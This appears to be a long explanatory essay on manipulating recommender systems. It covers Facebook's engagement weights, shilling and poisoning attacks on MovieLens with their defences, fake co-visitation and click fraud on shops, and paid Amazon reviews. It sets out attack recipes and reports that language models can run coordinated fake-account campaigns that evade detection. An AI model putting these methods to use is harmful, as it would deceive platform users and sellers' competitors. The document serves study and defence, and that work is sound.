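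Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. His colleague Dani Lever added that if Facebook were the chief cause of polarisation, it would be rising wherever the platform was popular, and that this was not happening. Both replies address whether Facebook divided society rather than the narrower claim that parties and publishers adapted to its ranking. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to addressing that claim when he said that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent and that the company had a team to limit the damage.

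### Changing the weights

One part of the ranking, called "downstream MSI", raised a post if the model predicted that people would comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. In spring 2020, Facebook removed this part for civic and health content, after early tests showed that reducing it limited the spread of false content. Hagey and Horwitz don't give the size of the effect. When staff proposed extending the change to other content, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI.

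Because the fix covered only two topics, it also depended on software recognising those topics. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan for countries at risk of violence, notes that the civic classifier missed a lot of content in many of them. Staff therefore proposed a month-long test of removing the component for all content, which would not require judging what a post was about. They would compare this with two other methods that also ignored topic: slowing down posts that were spreading quickly and demoting posts that had already passed through two or more reshares.

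Fraxanet and colleagues studied clicks on 1,231 popular news sites around this time and found that engagement fell after early 2020, when Facebook appears to have cut the weight of reshares. But the ideological gap between the news that conservatives and liberals clicked on widened sharply, and low-quality sites' share of clicks returned to about 30%. One possible reason is that comments kept their high weight and so became relatively more important. In the two-post example, the attack still leads by 480 to 220 when reshares are dropped altogether. However, the pandemic began at about the same time and may explain much of the change.

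The angry reaction's weight has the best-documented history. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook gave every emoji reaction a weight of 5 in 2017 and cut it to 4 in 2018. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts. The company cut all reactions to 1.5 in 2020, then cut the angry reaction to zero that September. Afterwards, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook didn't change.

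The lack of a trade-off is less surprising given how rare the angry reaction was. People used it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes, so removing it from the ranking formula changed few scores except on posts that drew a lot of anger. In the same round of changes, Facebook also raised the weight of "love" and "sad" to 2 and stopped counting single-character comments, which may explain part of the improvement.

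Another flaw was that demotions didn't work on posts with very high scores. Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged harmful, which was enough to move an average post, with a few hundred points, down the feed. But scores had no upper limit, and the few posts that reached a billion points stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

Around the 2020 election, Facebook also gave extra weight to its scores for the quality of news sources, but it soon returned to the old ranking, as The Week's *Facebook's amoral algorithms* recounts. Talaga and colleagues cite an analysis of browsing by 1.3 million Americans, which found that the measure reduced daily visits to low-quality publishers but had little effect on their traffic from month to month. After the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook capped the multiplier for live video at 60, down from a previous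 high of 600.

### Experiments on engagement ranking

Controlled comparisons support the claim that engagement ranking favours anger. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users. They collected the top ten tweets from each user's ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the user followed, and asked the user about each tweet without saying which feed it came from.

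Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. Users liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, but they preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues then reordered the tweets by whether users said they wanted to see more like them. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the other side, so ranking by survey answers instead of engagement could leave people with a more one-sided feed.

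*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tests the mechanism more directly, with an experiment that varied how much active engagement counted towards a news item's rank. Giving engagement more weight made extreme items more visible, because people with extreme views engaged more, and less extreme users then interacted with those items too. Personalisation affected polarisation more than the weight given to engagement did.

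Other experiments change the feed and measure the effect on attitudes. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers built a browser extension that intercepted each batch of 35 posts on X and reordered the political ones by hostility, which affected how people felt about the other side. By contrast, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that cutting exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% for several months had no measurable effect on attitudes. An experiment in the same project that removed reshares, listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, also found no detectable effect on beliefs.

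### What a test on users misses

None of these experiments could detect a change in what publishers make. A party writes the same posts for people in the treatment group as for everyone else, and it responds to its total reach. If only 1% of users have a new ranking, the old one still determines almost all of that reach.

Suppose 10% of available posts are divisive and a new ranking doubles their share of the feed. After launch, publishers adapt, and the share of available posts that are divisive rises to 20%.

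| Stage | Divisive share of supply | Feed under old ranking | Feed under new ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test before launch | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| After publishers adapt | 20% | 20% | 40% |

The test before launch measures an increase of 10 percentage points. If the operator keeps a small holdout group on the old ranking, the difference between the groups eventually reaches 20 points. The full increase is 30 points, from 10% to 40%, but the comparison misses 10 of them because the holdout group also sees what publishers now produce. For the same reason, an experiment that finds no change in attitudes when a few users switch rankings is weak evidence of what would happen if everyone switched and publishers stopped writing for the old ranking.

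An operator could measure more of a ranking change's full effect by launching it in some countries before others. Polish parties write mainly for Polish users, so if the change launched first in Poland, they could adapt their posts to it while parties elsewhere served as a comparison. With few countries, though, an election in one of them could easily distort the result.

### What to measure before changing a weight

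The operator has to start measuring supply before the ranking change to have a baseline. It should regularly sample what publishers, parties and other large producers post, however many people see it, and record the number of posts, their topics and their tone. People should label some of the sample by hand in each language, since a classifier with gaps like those in Facebook's would miss shifts in posting where they might matter most. Asking producers what they have started doing differently takes little effort, and it gave Facebook some of its clearest warnings.

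The operator should also set quality limits in advance. For example, it might reverse the change if low-quality news gains more than one percentage point of exposure, or if users' ratings of their feeds fall by a set amount. When Facebook staff proposed removing downstream MSI more widely, the company set a limit to protect engagement rather than quality. A maximum score, tested together with the demotions, would keep a few posts from scoring too high for the demotions to work.

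A small holdout group of users should stay on the old ranking for a year or more. Facebook surveyed users in a ranking holdout in 2018, according to the list of documents in Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. Such a group can also help to monitor producers if its ranking model is not retrained on new data. If the posts in the group's feeds then become angrier, the cause must be a change in the available posts or in whom the users follow, and the supply sample can help to tell which.

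## Fake profiles in a film recommender: attacks and defences on public data

The publishers and parties that adapted to Facebook's ranking had real audiences, but outsiders can also change what a recommender learns by adding fake users. Researchers have studied these attacks, known as shilling attacks, for more than twenty years, mostly on data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site at the University of Minnesota. The university publishes old ratings from the site, so anyone can add fake users to a copy, train a recommender on it and count how many real users would then be recommended the attacker's film.

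### How to fake a film fan

A fake user who rates only the target film has nothing in common with most real users, so the rating has little effect on what those users see. Attackers therefore also rate other films, called filler items. The classic attacks differ mainly in how the attacker chooses and rates the filler. Wang and colleagues trace two of them, the random attack and the average attack, to a 2004 paper by Shyong Lam and John Riedl. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes these and several later attacks, including the bandwagon attack.

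In the invented example below, the attacker wants to push an obscure horror film on a site where the average rating is 3.6 stars.

| Type of profile | Target | Famous comedy (average 4.3) | Minor drama (average 2.4) | Similar horror film (average 3.2) | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | Average and spread of all ratings |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Average and spread for each film |
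| Bandwagon | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | Which films are popular, and the spread of all ratings |
| Segment | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | What horror fans like |
| Love/hate | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nothing |

The average profile's ratings are close to most people's for most films, so a recommender that looks for similar users will match it with many of them. The bandwagon profile also matches many users, because it rates famous films that appear in many real histories, and it takes less effort to build because anyone can find out which films are famous. The segment profile imitates a horror fan's ratings to match a narrower group of users. In a nuke attack, the attacker gives the target film one star instead of five.

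Knowing more about the ratings doesn't always help the attacker. In *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added fake users equal to 5% of the real ones to a set of Amazon book ratings. Against one matrix factorisation model, random profiles put the target in the top ten for 10% of users, while average profiles, which require more knowledge of the ratings, did so for 7%.

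All these attacks share a weakness. Every profile follows the same recipe, so an operator who knows the recipe can pick the profiles out.

### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Newer attacks leave the choice of filler to an algorithm. The attacker looks for the fake data F that gives the target the most exposure after the platform has trained its model on real and fake data together:

choose F to maximise: exposure of the target under the model θ(F)

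where θ(F) = the model with the smallest training error on the real data plus F

This is a two-level optimisation problem because the attacker has to train a whole model to score each set of fake profiles. There are far too many sets to try them all. On a version of MovieLens with 3,232 films, one fake user can choose 38 films in more than 10⁸⁸ ways.

Many attackers therefore use gradients, which estimate how the target's exposure would change if a fake user's interest in a particular film rose slightly. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* describes a typical search:

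1. Give each fake user a tentative set of films.
2. Train a model on the real data and the fake profiles.
3. Calculate how a small change in each fake user's interest in each film would affect the target's exposure.
4. Adjust those interests in the direction that increases exposure, and keep each fake user's 38 highest-scoring films.
5. Return to step 2 and repeat.

The limit of 38 films is the average number that real users in this dataset like, so the fake accounts aren't conspicuously active. This limit hinders the attacker less than one might expect. When the researchers let fake users choose more films, the attack improved at first but then weakened, perhaps because the extra films diluted the link to the target.

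The same method works for other goals. In *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Wang and Ge (2026) choose fake profiles that widen the gap in recommendation quality between men and women. They suggest that a competitor might do this to damage a platform's reputation or get it into legal trouble.

### Attacking a substitute model

In step 2, attackers usually have to train a substitute for the platform's model. If the resulting profiles also work on the platform's model, researchers call this transfer.

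Fake profiles designed against a substitute model often lose some of their effect when the platform uses a different one. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* tests an older attack, RevAdv, with WRMF as the substitute. WRMF is a matrix factorisation model for records of behaviour, like the one Hu and colleagues built for television. When the platform also used WRMF, the attack raised the share of users with a target film in their top ten by 32%. When the platform used one of three other models, the increase was 16% to 22%.

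One reason is that the search exploits quirks of the substitute model. Suppose one set of fake profiles wins 100 viewers on the substitute, but only 40 if the model changes slightly. Another set wins 90 on the substitute and 70 on the changed model. An ordinary attack picks the first set, although the second is the better choice against an unknown model.

The sharpness-aware attack looks for the second kind. After training the substitute, it shifts the model's parameters a short distance in the direction that hurts the attack most. It then improves the fake profiles against this shifted model:

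choose F to maximise: the lowest exposure under θ(F) + Δ, over all small shifts Δ

The table below shows the share of real users who had at least one of five target films in their top 20. The attacker controlled 60 fake accounts, or 1% of the number of real users, and used WRMF as the substitute throughout.

| Platform's model | No attack | Random profiles | RevAdv | RevAdv with the sharpness-aware step |
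|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 6.1% | 6.2% | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| BPR | 2.9% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| LightGCN | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 6.4% |
| SGL | 1.7% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

BPR compares films in pairs and learns to score the one the user chose above the one they didn't. LightGCN and SGL pass information along a network that links users to the films they liked.

The extra step helped least on WRMF, where the attacker had already guessed the right type of model, and much more on BPR and LightGCN. On BPR, the 60 fake accounts reached about 84 more people. Random profiles had almost no effect at this budget.

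A more sophisticated substitute model doesn't always make the attack more effective. When the researchers designed RevAdv's profiles on LightGCN, the attack worked better against LightGCN but worse against WRMF and BPR. They suggest the profiles depended on details of how LightGCN passes information through its network.

The researchers also give a mathematical argument for their method, but it assumes that the platform's parameters are close to the substitute's. Models with different structures may not meet that condition, so the experiments are better evidence than the mathematical argument.

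Transfer also depends on the target film's popularity. Obscure films were harder to push into users' top 20, probably because they started further from most users' tastes. This was true even though fake ratings change an obscure film's average more. Ten five-star ratings raise a film with 20 ratings from 3.0 to 3.7, but barely change the average of a film with 2,000. On BPR, the sharpness-aware attack raised the share of users who were recommended an unpopular target from 0.29% to 0.48%, or from about 17 people to 29. For popular targets, the share rose from 4.7% to 7.6%. The attack would therefore do much less for an unknown film than the headline figures suggest.

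### Fake users run by language models

A language model can invent a plausible film fan without access to anyone's ratings. Gu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the title and category of a target Amazon product. The model inferred the kind of person who would like it, including their age, job and interests. The researchers used a second prompt to check that this person would want the product. The model then chose and rated other products in character, and wrote reviews.

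The results depended heavily on the recommender and the data. The table shows how often the target reached a user's top ten in one model that used only ratings, again with 5% fake users. The segmented attack here was a crude version that gave popular products the highest rating and random filler the lowest.

| Products | Random profiles | Segmented profiles | Profiles from the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
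| Books | 10.0% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Car parts and accessories | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| Pet supplies | 7.0% | 11.6% | 9.3% |

The crude attack matched the language model on books and beat it on pet supplies. But the crude attack did much worse against a second recommender, where the language model's profiles had the highest hit rate on all three datasets. Gu and colleagues also found that people with little purchase history were easier to influence, probably because the recommender had less real information about them.

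Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, used a language model to coordinate a group of fake accounts. In each of up to 18 rounds, the model gives every account one of four jobs: test how the platform responds, rate ordinary items as cover, promote the target, or do nothing. It monitors the recommendations its accounts receive. If the platform seems to be discarding their ratings, it slows the campaign or replaces the most exposed accounts.

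The test used the smaller MovieLens dataset, which has 943 users and 1,682 films, with a matrix factorisation model and unpopular target films. Without an attack, a target reached the top ten for 0.18% of users. Random profiles raised this to 0.41%, the best earlier attack to 1.36% and the coordinated campaign to 4.0%. A campaign took about 24 minutes to run.

Campaigns were also more effective with stronger language models. In one comparison, the target reached 2.2% of users with Google's small Gemma 2 2B and 4.2% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The attack may therefore become more effective as language models improve, even without further research on recommenders.

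### Deleting suspicious profiles

The most direct defence is to find fake profiles and delete them before training. One long-standing method uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that explain most of the differences between users. Fake profiles made from a single recipe tend to cluster tightly when the operator plots users by these patterns, while real people are more spread out. Unlike many other detectors, PCA doesn't need labelled examples of fake users, which Cheng and colleagues point out are hard to get from real platforms.

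Detection with PCA relies on fake profiles standing out, and attackers can design profiles that don't. In a plot of 1,000 real users and all 60 fake ones, RevAdv's profiles formed tight clusters, while those from the sharpness-aware attack were scattered among the real users.

Even a good detector has trouble when fake profiles are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 profiles are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fake profiles and wrongly flags 2% of the real ones.

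| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Real | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Only 90 of the 288 flagged profiles (31%) are fake. An operator who deleted all 288 would remove more than twice as many real profiles as fake ones. The real profiles would probably include many from people with unusual tastes, whose ratings are the hardest to replace.

The same detector looks much better in a test with more fake profiles. If 30% of profiles were fake, 95% of those it flagged would be fake.

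Published precision figures can mislead when fake profiles are more common in the test data than on the platform. On the larger MovieLens dataset, Nguyen and colleagues report that PCA caught 77% of the profiles from an earlier attack, that 93.5% of the profiles it flagged were fake, and that its overall accuracy was 91%. These figures imply that about a third of the test profiles were fake and that PCA wrongly flagged 2.5% of real users. With the same error rates on a platform where 1% of profiles are fake, only 24% of flagged profiles would be fake.

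PCA caught only 28.5% of the coordinated campaign's profiles, and the figures for that test imply it also wrongly flagged 58% of real users. Both tests drew their real users from the same dataset, so something else about the set-up may have differed between them. If so, comparing them may exaggerate how well the campaign evades detection.

A second check can reduce false alarms. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first screens users by their behaviour, which takes little computation. A language model then checks whether the titles and descriptions of a suspect's chosen items make sense together. In the example above, a second check with the same error rates and independent mistakes would leave 81 fake profiles and about 4 real ones, so 95% of the profiles that failed both checks would be fake. But 19 fake profiles would escape instead of 10. Real people with odd tastes may also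 fail both checks, which would make the improvement smaller.

Deleting suspicious data can fail even when the detector's first picks are accurate. In *Trust-GRS*, Mu, Liu and colleagues ranked data from the Chinese review site Douban by how suspicious it looked. When they deleted the most suspicious 1%, 98% of what they removed was fake, but when they deleted 10%, more than a third of it was real. After these deletions, the recommender still recommended some target items, and its performance fell by up to 41%.

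### Training a model to withstand fake users

An operator can instead leave suspicious profiles in the data and try to limit their influence. One method, APT, adds more fake profiles, designed to help the model fit real behaviour so that the attacker's profiles influence it less. The method assumes that these added profiles will counteract attacks nobody has seen yet. It also requires the operator to design them and train the model on them.

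Adversarial perturbation instead changes the model's user and item vectors during training. At each step, the system shifts the vectors slightly in the direction that most increases the prediction error, then adjusts the model to predict well despite the shift. This is similar to the sharpness-aware attack, but here the defender prepares for the worst nearby case. A recent version, PamaCF, sets the size of each user's shift according to the size of that user's vector. The approach assumes that an attack has much the same effect as these small shifts. It requires extra calculation at every step, and shifts that are too large can make ordinary recommendations worse.

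*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* compares PCA, APT and PamaCF in a group attack, where the attacker wants women but not men to see the target films. It measures the gap between the share of women who have a target film in their top ten and the share of men who do. On BPR, this gap was 1.12 percentage points without an attack, because the popular films chosen as targets already appealed slightly more to women.

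| Attack on BPR | No defence | PCA | APT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RevAdv | 1.53 | 1.36 | 1.28 | 1.23 |
| RevAdv with the sharpness-aware step | 3.62 | 2.54 | 2.79 | 2.34 |

All three defences helped, but the stronger attack still produced a gap of 2.34 points against the best of them, more than the 1.53 points that the older attack produced with no defence. An operator who had tested PamaCF only against RevAdv would have greatly overestimated how well it protects the system.

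PamaCF removed about half of the increase that the stronger attack caused. On LightGCN it removed just under two-fifths. Both estimates assume that the defence doesn't change the gap when there is no attack. The measure is a difference, so an attack can increase it by reaching more women or fewer men.

### Giving suspicious data less weight

Mu and colleagues take a middle course between deleting suspicious profiles and trusting them fully. They noticed that, across nine attacks, the model learned to predict fake users' behaviour faster than real users'. They suspect that this is because fake users are few and resemble each other. Their method has two stages:

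1. Train the recommender briefly and select the users whose behaviour it already predicts best. Many of them should be fake.
2. Look for items that many of these users share, and estimate from this how likely each item is to be an attacker's target.
3. Estimate how likely each user in the whole dataset is to be fake, from the items that user has chosen.
4. Start the second stage by training the recommender again, with less weight on users and items that are probably fake.

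The third step can catch fake users whom the first missed. The method doesn't need labelled examples, but it assumes that the model learns fake data faster than real data and that fake users share targets. Accounts that vary their behaviour, as in the coordinated campaign, might weaken the first assumption, and spreading the accounts over many targets would weaken the second.

In tests with 5% fake users, the method reduced the target items' appearances in users' top 50 to zero for all 12 attacks on all three datasets. PCA barely helped. On MovieLens, for example, the strongest attack put the targets in the top 50 for 0.29% of users with no defence and 0.28% with PCA.

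A score of zero has a drawback, because a target item may also have real fans. Once the method labels an item as fake, it reduces the weight of everyone's interest in that item. An attacker might exploit this by creating obviously fake fans for a rival's film, so that the defence suppresses it. The operator could guard against this by removing the suspicious users' influence but leaving the item's other ratings at full weight.

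### A guarantee against any fake ratings

All the defences so far rely on assumptions about how fake users behave. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a guarantee that holds for a limited number of fake users, whatever ratings they give.

PORE trains many small recommenders, each on a random sample of users. Each recommender votes for the films it would recommend to a given user, and PORE recommends the films with the most votes. If fake users are rare, many samples contain none, so the attacker can't influence the votes of recommenders trained on those samples.

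For the smaller MovieLens dataset, each sample has 200 users. With one fake user among 943 real ones, 79% of samples contain no fake user. With nine fake users (about 1%), only 12% of samples contain none. The method's main trade-off is in sample size. Samples of 50 users would raise the 12% to 61%, but each small recommender would then have less data to learn from.

PORE uses the votes to calculate a number r for each person. At least r of the person's top ten films are guaranteed to stay in the top ten under any attack with a given number of fake users. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong because PORE estimates vote shares from a finite number of small recommenders. The operator sets this chance in advance (0.1% in the main tests).

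The protection barely affects accuracy in ordinary use. The researchers hid a quarter of each person's ratings during training. On the smaller dataset, 33.3% of PORE's top ten recommendations were films whose ratings had been hidden, compared with 33.1% for a standard recommender. Computing time is the larger drawback, because PORE trains 100,000 small recommenders by default. For a dataset with 10 million ratings, the researchers reduced this to 1,000 because each one took longer to train.

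The guarantee also protects less against push attacks than it seems to, because the attacker needs only one place in the list. Even if nine of a person's ten recommended films are certain to stay, the attacker's film can take the tenth place. Jia and colleagues say they cover only attacks on overall quality and leave a guarantee against promotion to future work. Their guarantee also assumes that the attacker can only add new accounts, so it doesn't cover hijacked real accounts.

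### From MovieLens to a real platform

How far these results apply to a real platform depends partly on what attackers can find out. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* assumes that attackers have the real users' data but not the model. Wang and Ge consider this reasonable because outsiders can see many ratings on open platforms. The assumption is more plausible for a shop with public reviews than for a streaming service that keeps viewing histories private. The language model attacks are more worrying in this respect because they need much less data.

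The datasets are also small and old. The larger MovieLens set has only 6,040 users, who joined in 2000. It has fewer than 4,000 films, so each target has an unusually good chance of reaching a top 20.

A bigger catalogue makes an attack less efficient. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* tests attacks on Amazon book data with 52,643 users and 91,599 books. The attacker controlled 526 accounts, equal to 1% of the number of real users. Depending on the recommender, the strongest attack put a target book in the top 20 for the equivalent of only 21 to 48 more people. On MovieLens, 60 accounts reached more additional people than that when the recommender was BPR.

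In these tests, the attacker also gets accounts at no cost. A live platform may require a phone number or a purchase, limit how fast new accounts can act, or ignore their ratings for the first few weeks. These checks can make 526 accounts expensive to create or slow to take effect without any change to the recommender, but they also inconvenience honest newcomers.

Most of these experiments retrain the recommender only once after adding the fake data. Even in Nguyen and colleagues' 18-round campaign, the final test trains each recommender once on all the accumulated data. Such a test can't show whether the attack starts a feedback loop, so it could make the attack look weaker or stronger than it would be in practice. Real fans could keep the target film prominent after the operator has deleted every fake account, or real viewers' low ratings could undo the attack.

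Published attacks may also be weaker than those a determined attacker would use. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of them fail to combine strong promotion with realistic behaviour, and so hide how serious the threat could be. Wang and Ge likewise warn that weak test attacks give a false sense of security.

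An operator can get a better answer by attacking a private copy of its own system. It should try both older attacks and the newest ones, and limit the simulated attacker to the number of accounts that could get past the operator's sign-up checks at a realistic price. Fake profiles should make up a realistic share of the data, perhaps 1% or less, so that the test gives a realistic count of the real users a detector would flag. The operator should then retrain the system for several rounds with simulated responses from real users, remove the fake accounts halfway through, and check whether the target's exposure returns to its old level.

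## Fake clicks and reviews in online shops

In the MovieLens tests, fake accounts cost the attacker nothing. In an online shop, a fake click costs almost nothing, but a convincing fake review usually requires someone to buy the product. Dishonest sellers use both, and a defence that works against one may do little against the other.

### Joint visits and "also viewed" lists

Many product pages show a list headed "customers who viewed this also viewed". To build it, the shop counts how many people visited both products in each pair, then adjusts for how popular each product is. One common measure is cosine similarity:

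similarity = visitors to both / √(visitors to A × visitors to B)

Suppose a popular kettle has 100 visitors, an unknown toaster has 10, and one person visited both. Their similarity is 1/√(100 × 10), or 0.03. The toaster's seller then sends 20 fake visitors to both pages, which raises the similarity to 21/√(120 × 30), or 0.35. If the products on the kettle's list score between 0.1 and 0.3, the toaster moves to the top.

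Real shoppers can then keep the toaster on the kettle's list. If 50 of the kettle's next 1,000 visitors click on the toaster, the two products have 51 real joint visitors. If the shop then deletes all 20 fake visitors, the similarity is 0.20, which is still high enough for the list.

The shop can weaken the attack by giving new accounts less weight. If each new account counts as a tenth of a visitor, the 20 fake accounts add only two visitors to each count. The similarity rises to 3/√(102 × 12), or about 0.09, and the toaster stays off the list. The seller would need 200 new accounts to reach 0.35. But the rule would also count 20 real newcomers who looked at both products as two visitors.

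A shop can also monitor for manipulation by recalculating each list using only established accounts. A pair that scores highly only among new accounts is worth checking, although it might reflect a real trend among new customers.

### Tests on five live services

*Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang, Gong and Cai, 2017) demonstrated this kind of attack on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. The attacker tries to get a target item into the recommendation lists of other items, which the researchers call "anchors". Because the attacker can make only a limited number of fake joint visits, the researchers use optimisation to choose the anchors and the number of visits for each.

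The method also works for nuke attacks. The attacker adds joint visits between an anchor and other items, so that those items push the target off the anchor's list. The target's own traffic may look normal.

Outsiders rarely know the visit counts, but they can estimate them. Yang and colleagues describe how attackers can add their own item as a probe and send joint visits to it and an anchor item until the probe appears on the anchor's list. If this takes six joint visits, the items already on the list probably have at least six each. In the live tests, the researchers opened pairs of pages repeatedly in one browser session, waited 48 to 72 hours and then checked the lists. They continued this cycle for about 21 days.

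One proposed defense is for sites to round their public view counts, for example by showing 3,827 views as "3,500+". This makes an attack harder to plan, but an attacker can still probe the system. Other proposals are CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop automated visits) and counting only registered users, which would leave out views from everyone who browses without an account.

These services have had almost a decade to change their systems, so the results don't show that the attack would work on them today. Researchers still use the idea. In *IndirectAD*, every fake profile contains both the target item and a "trigger" item. The attacker chooses the trigger by testing on a substitute model which candidate most helps promote the target.

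### Riding a popular product's coattails on Taobao

Sellers on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform, have a strong motive to use fake clicks and reviews. *Information Discovery in e-Commerce* (2024) cites a report that recommendations bring in most of the platform's revenue and traffic. *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the "Ride Item's Coattails" attack, in which fake clicks tie low-quality products to popular ones.

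The RICD detector treats the click log as a graph in which each click is a line between a customer and a product. If 20 fake accounts all click the same five popular products and the target product, the graph contains all 120 possible lines between them, which makes the group a biclique. RICD also looks for near-bicliques, so the accounts can't escape it just by skipping a few clicks.

An attacker can thin the pattern further, but this weakens the attack. If each account clicks the target and only two of the five popular products, the group has 60 of the 120 possible lines, but each popular product gets eight fake joint visitors instead of 20. In the kettle example, that would lower the similarity from 0.35 to 0.16. The target could still make the list, but lower down. Very small attacks are even harder to find because, as Feng, Yang and colleagues note in *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?*,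 they are mixed in with a lot of accidental co-occurrence.

Real shoppers can also form dense groups, for example when a popular livestream sends thousands of viewers to the same six products in one evening. Purchase records could help separate these viewers from fake accounts, but RICD uses only the pattern of clicks. Yu, Wang and colleagues, some of whom work at Alibaba, write in *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* (2023) that RICD also needs manual adjustment.

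Their own detector combines three kinds of evidence:

1. It repeatedly removes customers and products with few links until only a well-connected core remains. It does this with many different cut-offs and records which cores each customer and product belongs to.
2. It groups customers who have similar links and similar attributes, such as their number of purchases.
3. It learns from known cases of fraud to classify each click as real or fake.

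The detector judges individual clicks, so a platform could discard the false ones without deleting a customer's whole history. On Taobao data, its F1 score was at least 13.83% better than that of existing methods. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged clicks that are fake) with recall (the share of fake clicks that the detector flags). An operator can't tell from that gain how many honest clicks the detector would discard.

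The best evidence of production use is for a related system that catches click farms, which inflate a product's traffic. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS) built it with Alibaba to search billions of buyers and products in real time for bicliques, groups of buyers who are all linked to the same set of products. UTS's *Industry Showcase* reports that the system launched for the 2017 Double 11 sale, a Chinese shopping festival, and increased recall by 40%. Higher recall can come with more false alarms, so this figure alone doesn't show that the system was more accurate.

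### The market for five-star reviews

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) identified sellers who buy reviews by searching Facebook for groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. On an average day in 2020, the search found about 23 such groups, with about 16,000 members and 568 review requests each. Research assistants sampled posts over nine months and identified about 1,500 products, which the team then tracked on Amazon along with 2,714 competing products.

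Sellers wanted reviewers in the United States who had posted reviews before. Sellers asked these reviewers to find the product through a keyword search instead of a link, buy it, and wait ten days before posting. Once the five-star review appeared, the seller refunded the price. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24.

Fake reviews are more profitable for products that are cheap to make relative to their price. For a $25 product that costs $15 to make and on which Amazon charges 8%, a fake review costs the seller about $19 in production, tax and fees. Each additional real sale earns $8, so 2.4 extra sales pay for the review. If the product costs $20 to make, the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. Posting a fake bad review of a rival's product is less attractive, because the attacker pays the rival's full price and shares any benefit with all the other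 competitors.

After sellers began recruiting reviewers, the average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5. The number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, and sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. But many sellers cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time.

He and colleagues isolated the effect of fake reviews by using Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in mid-March 2020. Sellers of 74 products started recruiting fake reviewers around then, so they gained few or no extra reviews. Their products' sales rank, where a lower number means more sales, rose by about 22%. For products whose sellers had recruited at other times, it fell by about 16%. The pandemic was also spreading that month, but the difference between the groups disappeared when the researchers moved the assumed date of the deletion four weeks earlier or later.

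### What remained after sellers stopped buying

The boost to ratings soon faded. Eight weeks after recruitment stopped, the average rating in new reviews had fallen from 4.4 stars to 4.1, and sales also fell, as He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio report in *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruitment began, more than 20% of new ratings were one star. This is evidence against the idea that good new products use fake reviews merely to get started.

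The rating loop therefore seems to have a gain below 1, because real buyers find out what the product is like and their reviews correct its rating. Search position, however, improved during the campaigns and was still better two months after they ended, even as sales and ratings fell, so removing fake reviews may not remove the extra exposure they produced.

Amazon deleted about 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers had recruited fake reviewers, and the deletions seem to have been well targeted. But the median delay before deletion was 53 days, while the median recruitment campaign lasted six. The "verified purchase" label was little help in spotting fake reviews, since 98% of the deleted reviews had it, compared with 96% of those that stayed.

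### What shared reviewers reveal

Most products draw reviewers from millions of customers, but sellers who buy reviews draw on a much smaller pool. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to find those sellers. It builds a network in which two products are linked if they have reviewers in common. The most useful clue was how often a product's neighbours in this network were also linked to each other.

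| Information used by the detector | Review buyers caught | Other products correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Two network measures | 78.7% | 83.2% |
| Review text | 55.9% | 92.9% |
| All information, including images and timing | 83.2% | 88.1% |

Sellers can ask for different wording more easily than they can find a new group of reviewers, so the network measures should be harder to evade. But the detector that used all the information wrongly flagged 11.9% of products without bought reviews. As with the profile detectors in the film tests, the base rate matters. If fewer than about one in eight products had bought reviews, the detector would flag more honest products than dishonest ones.

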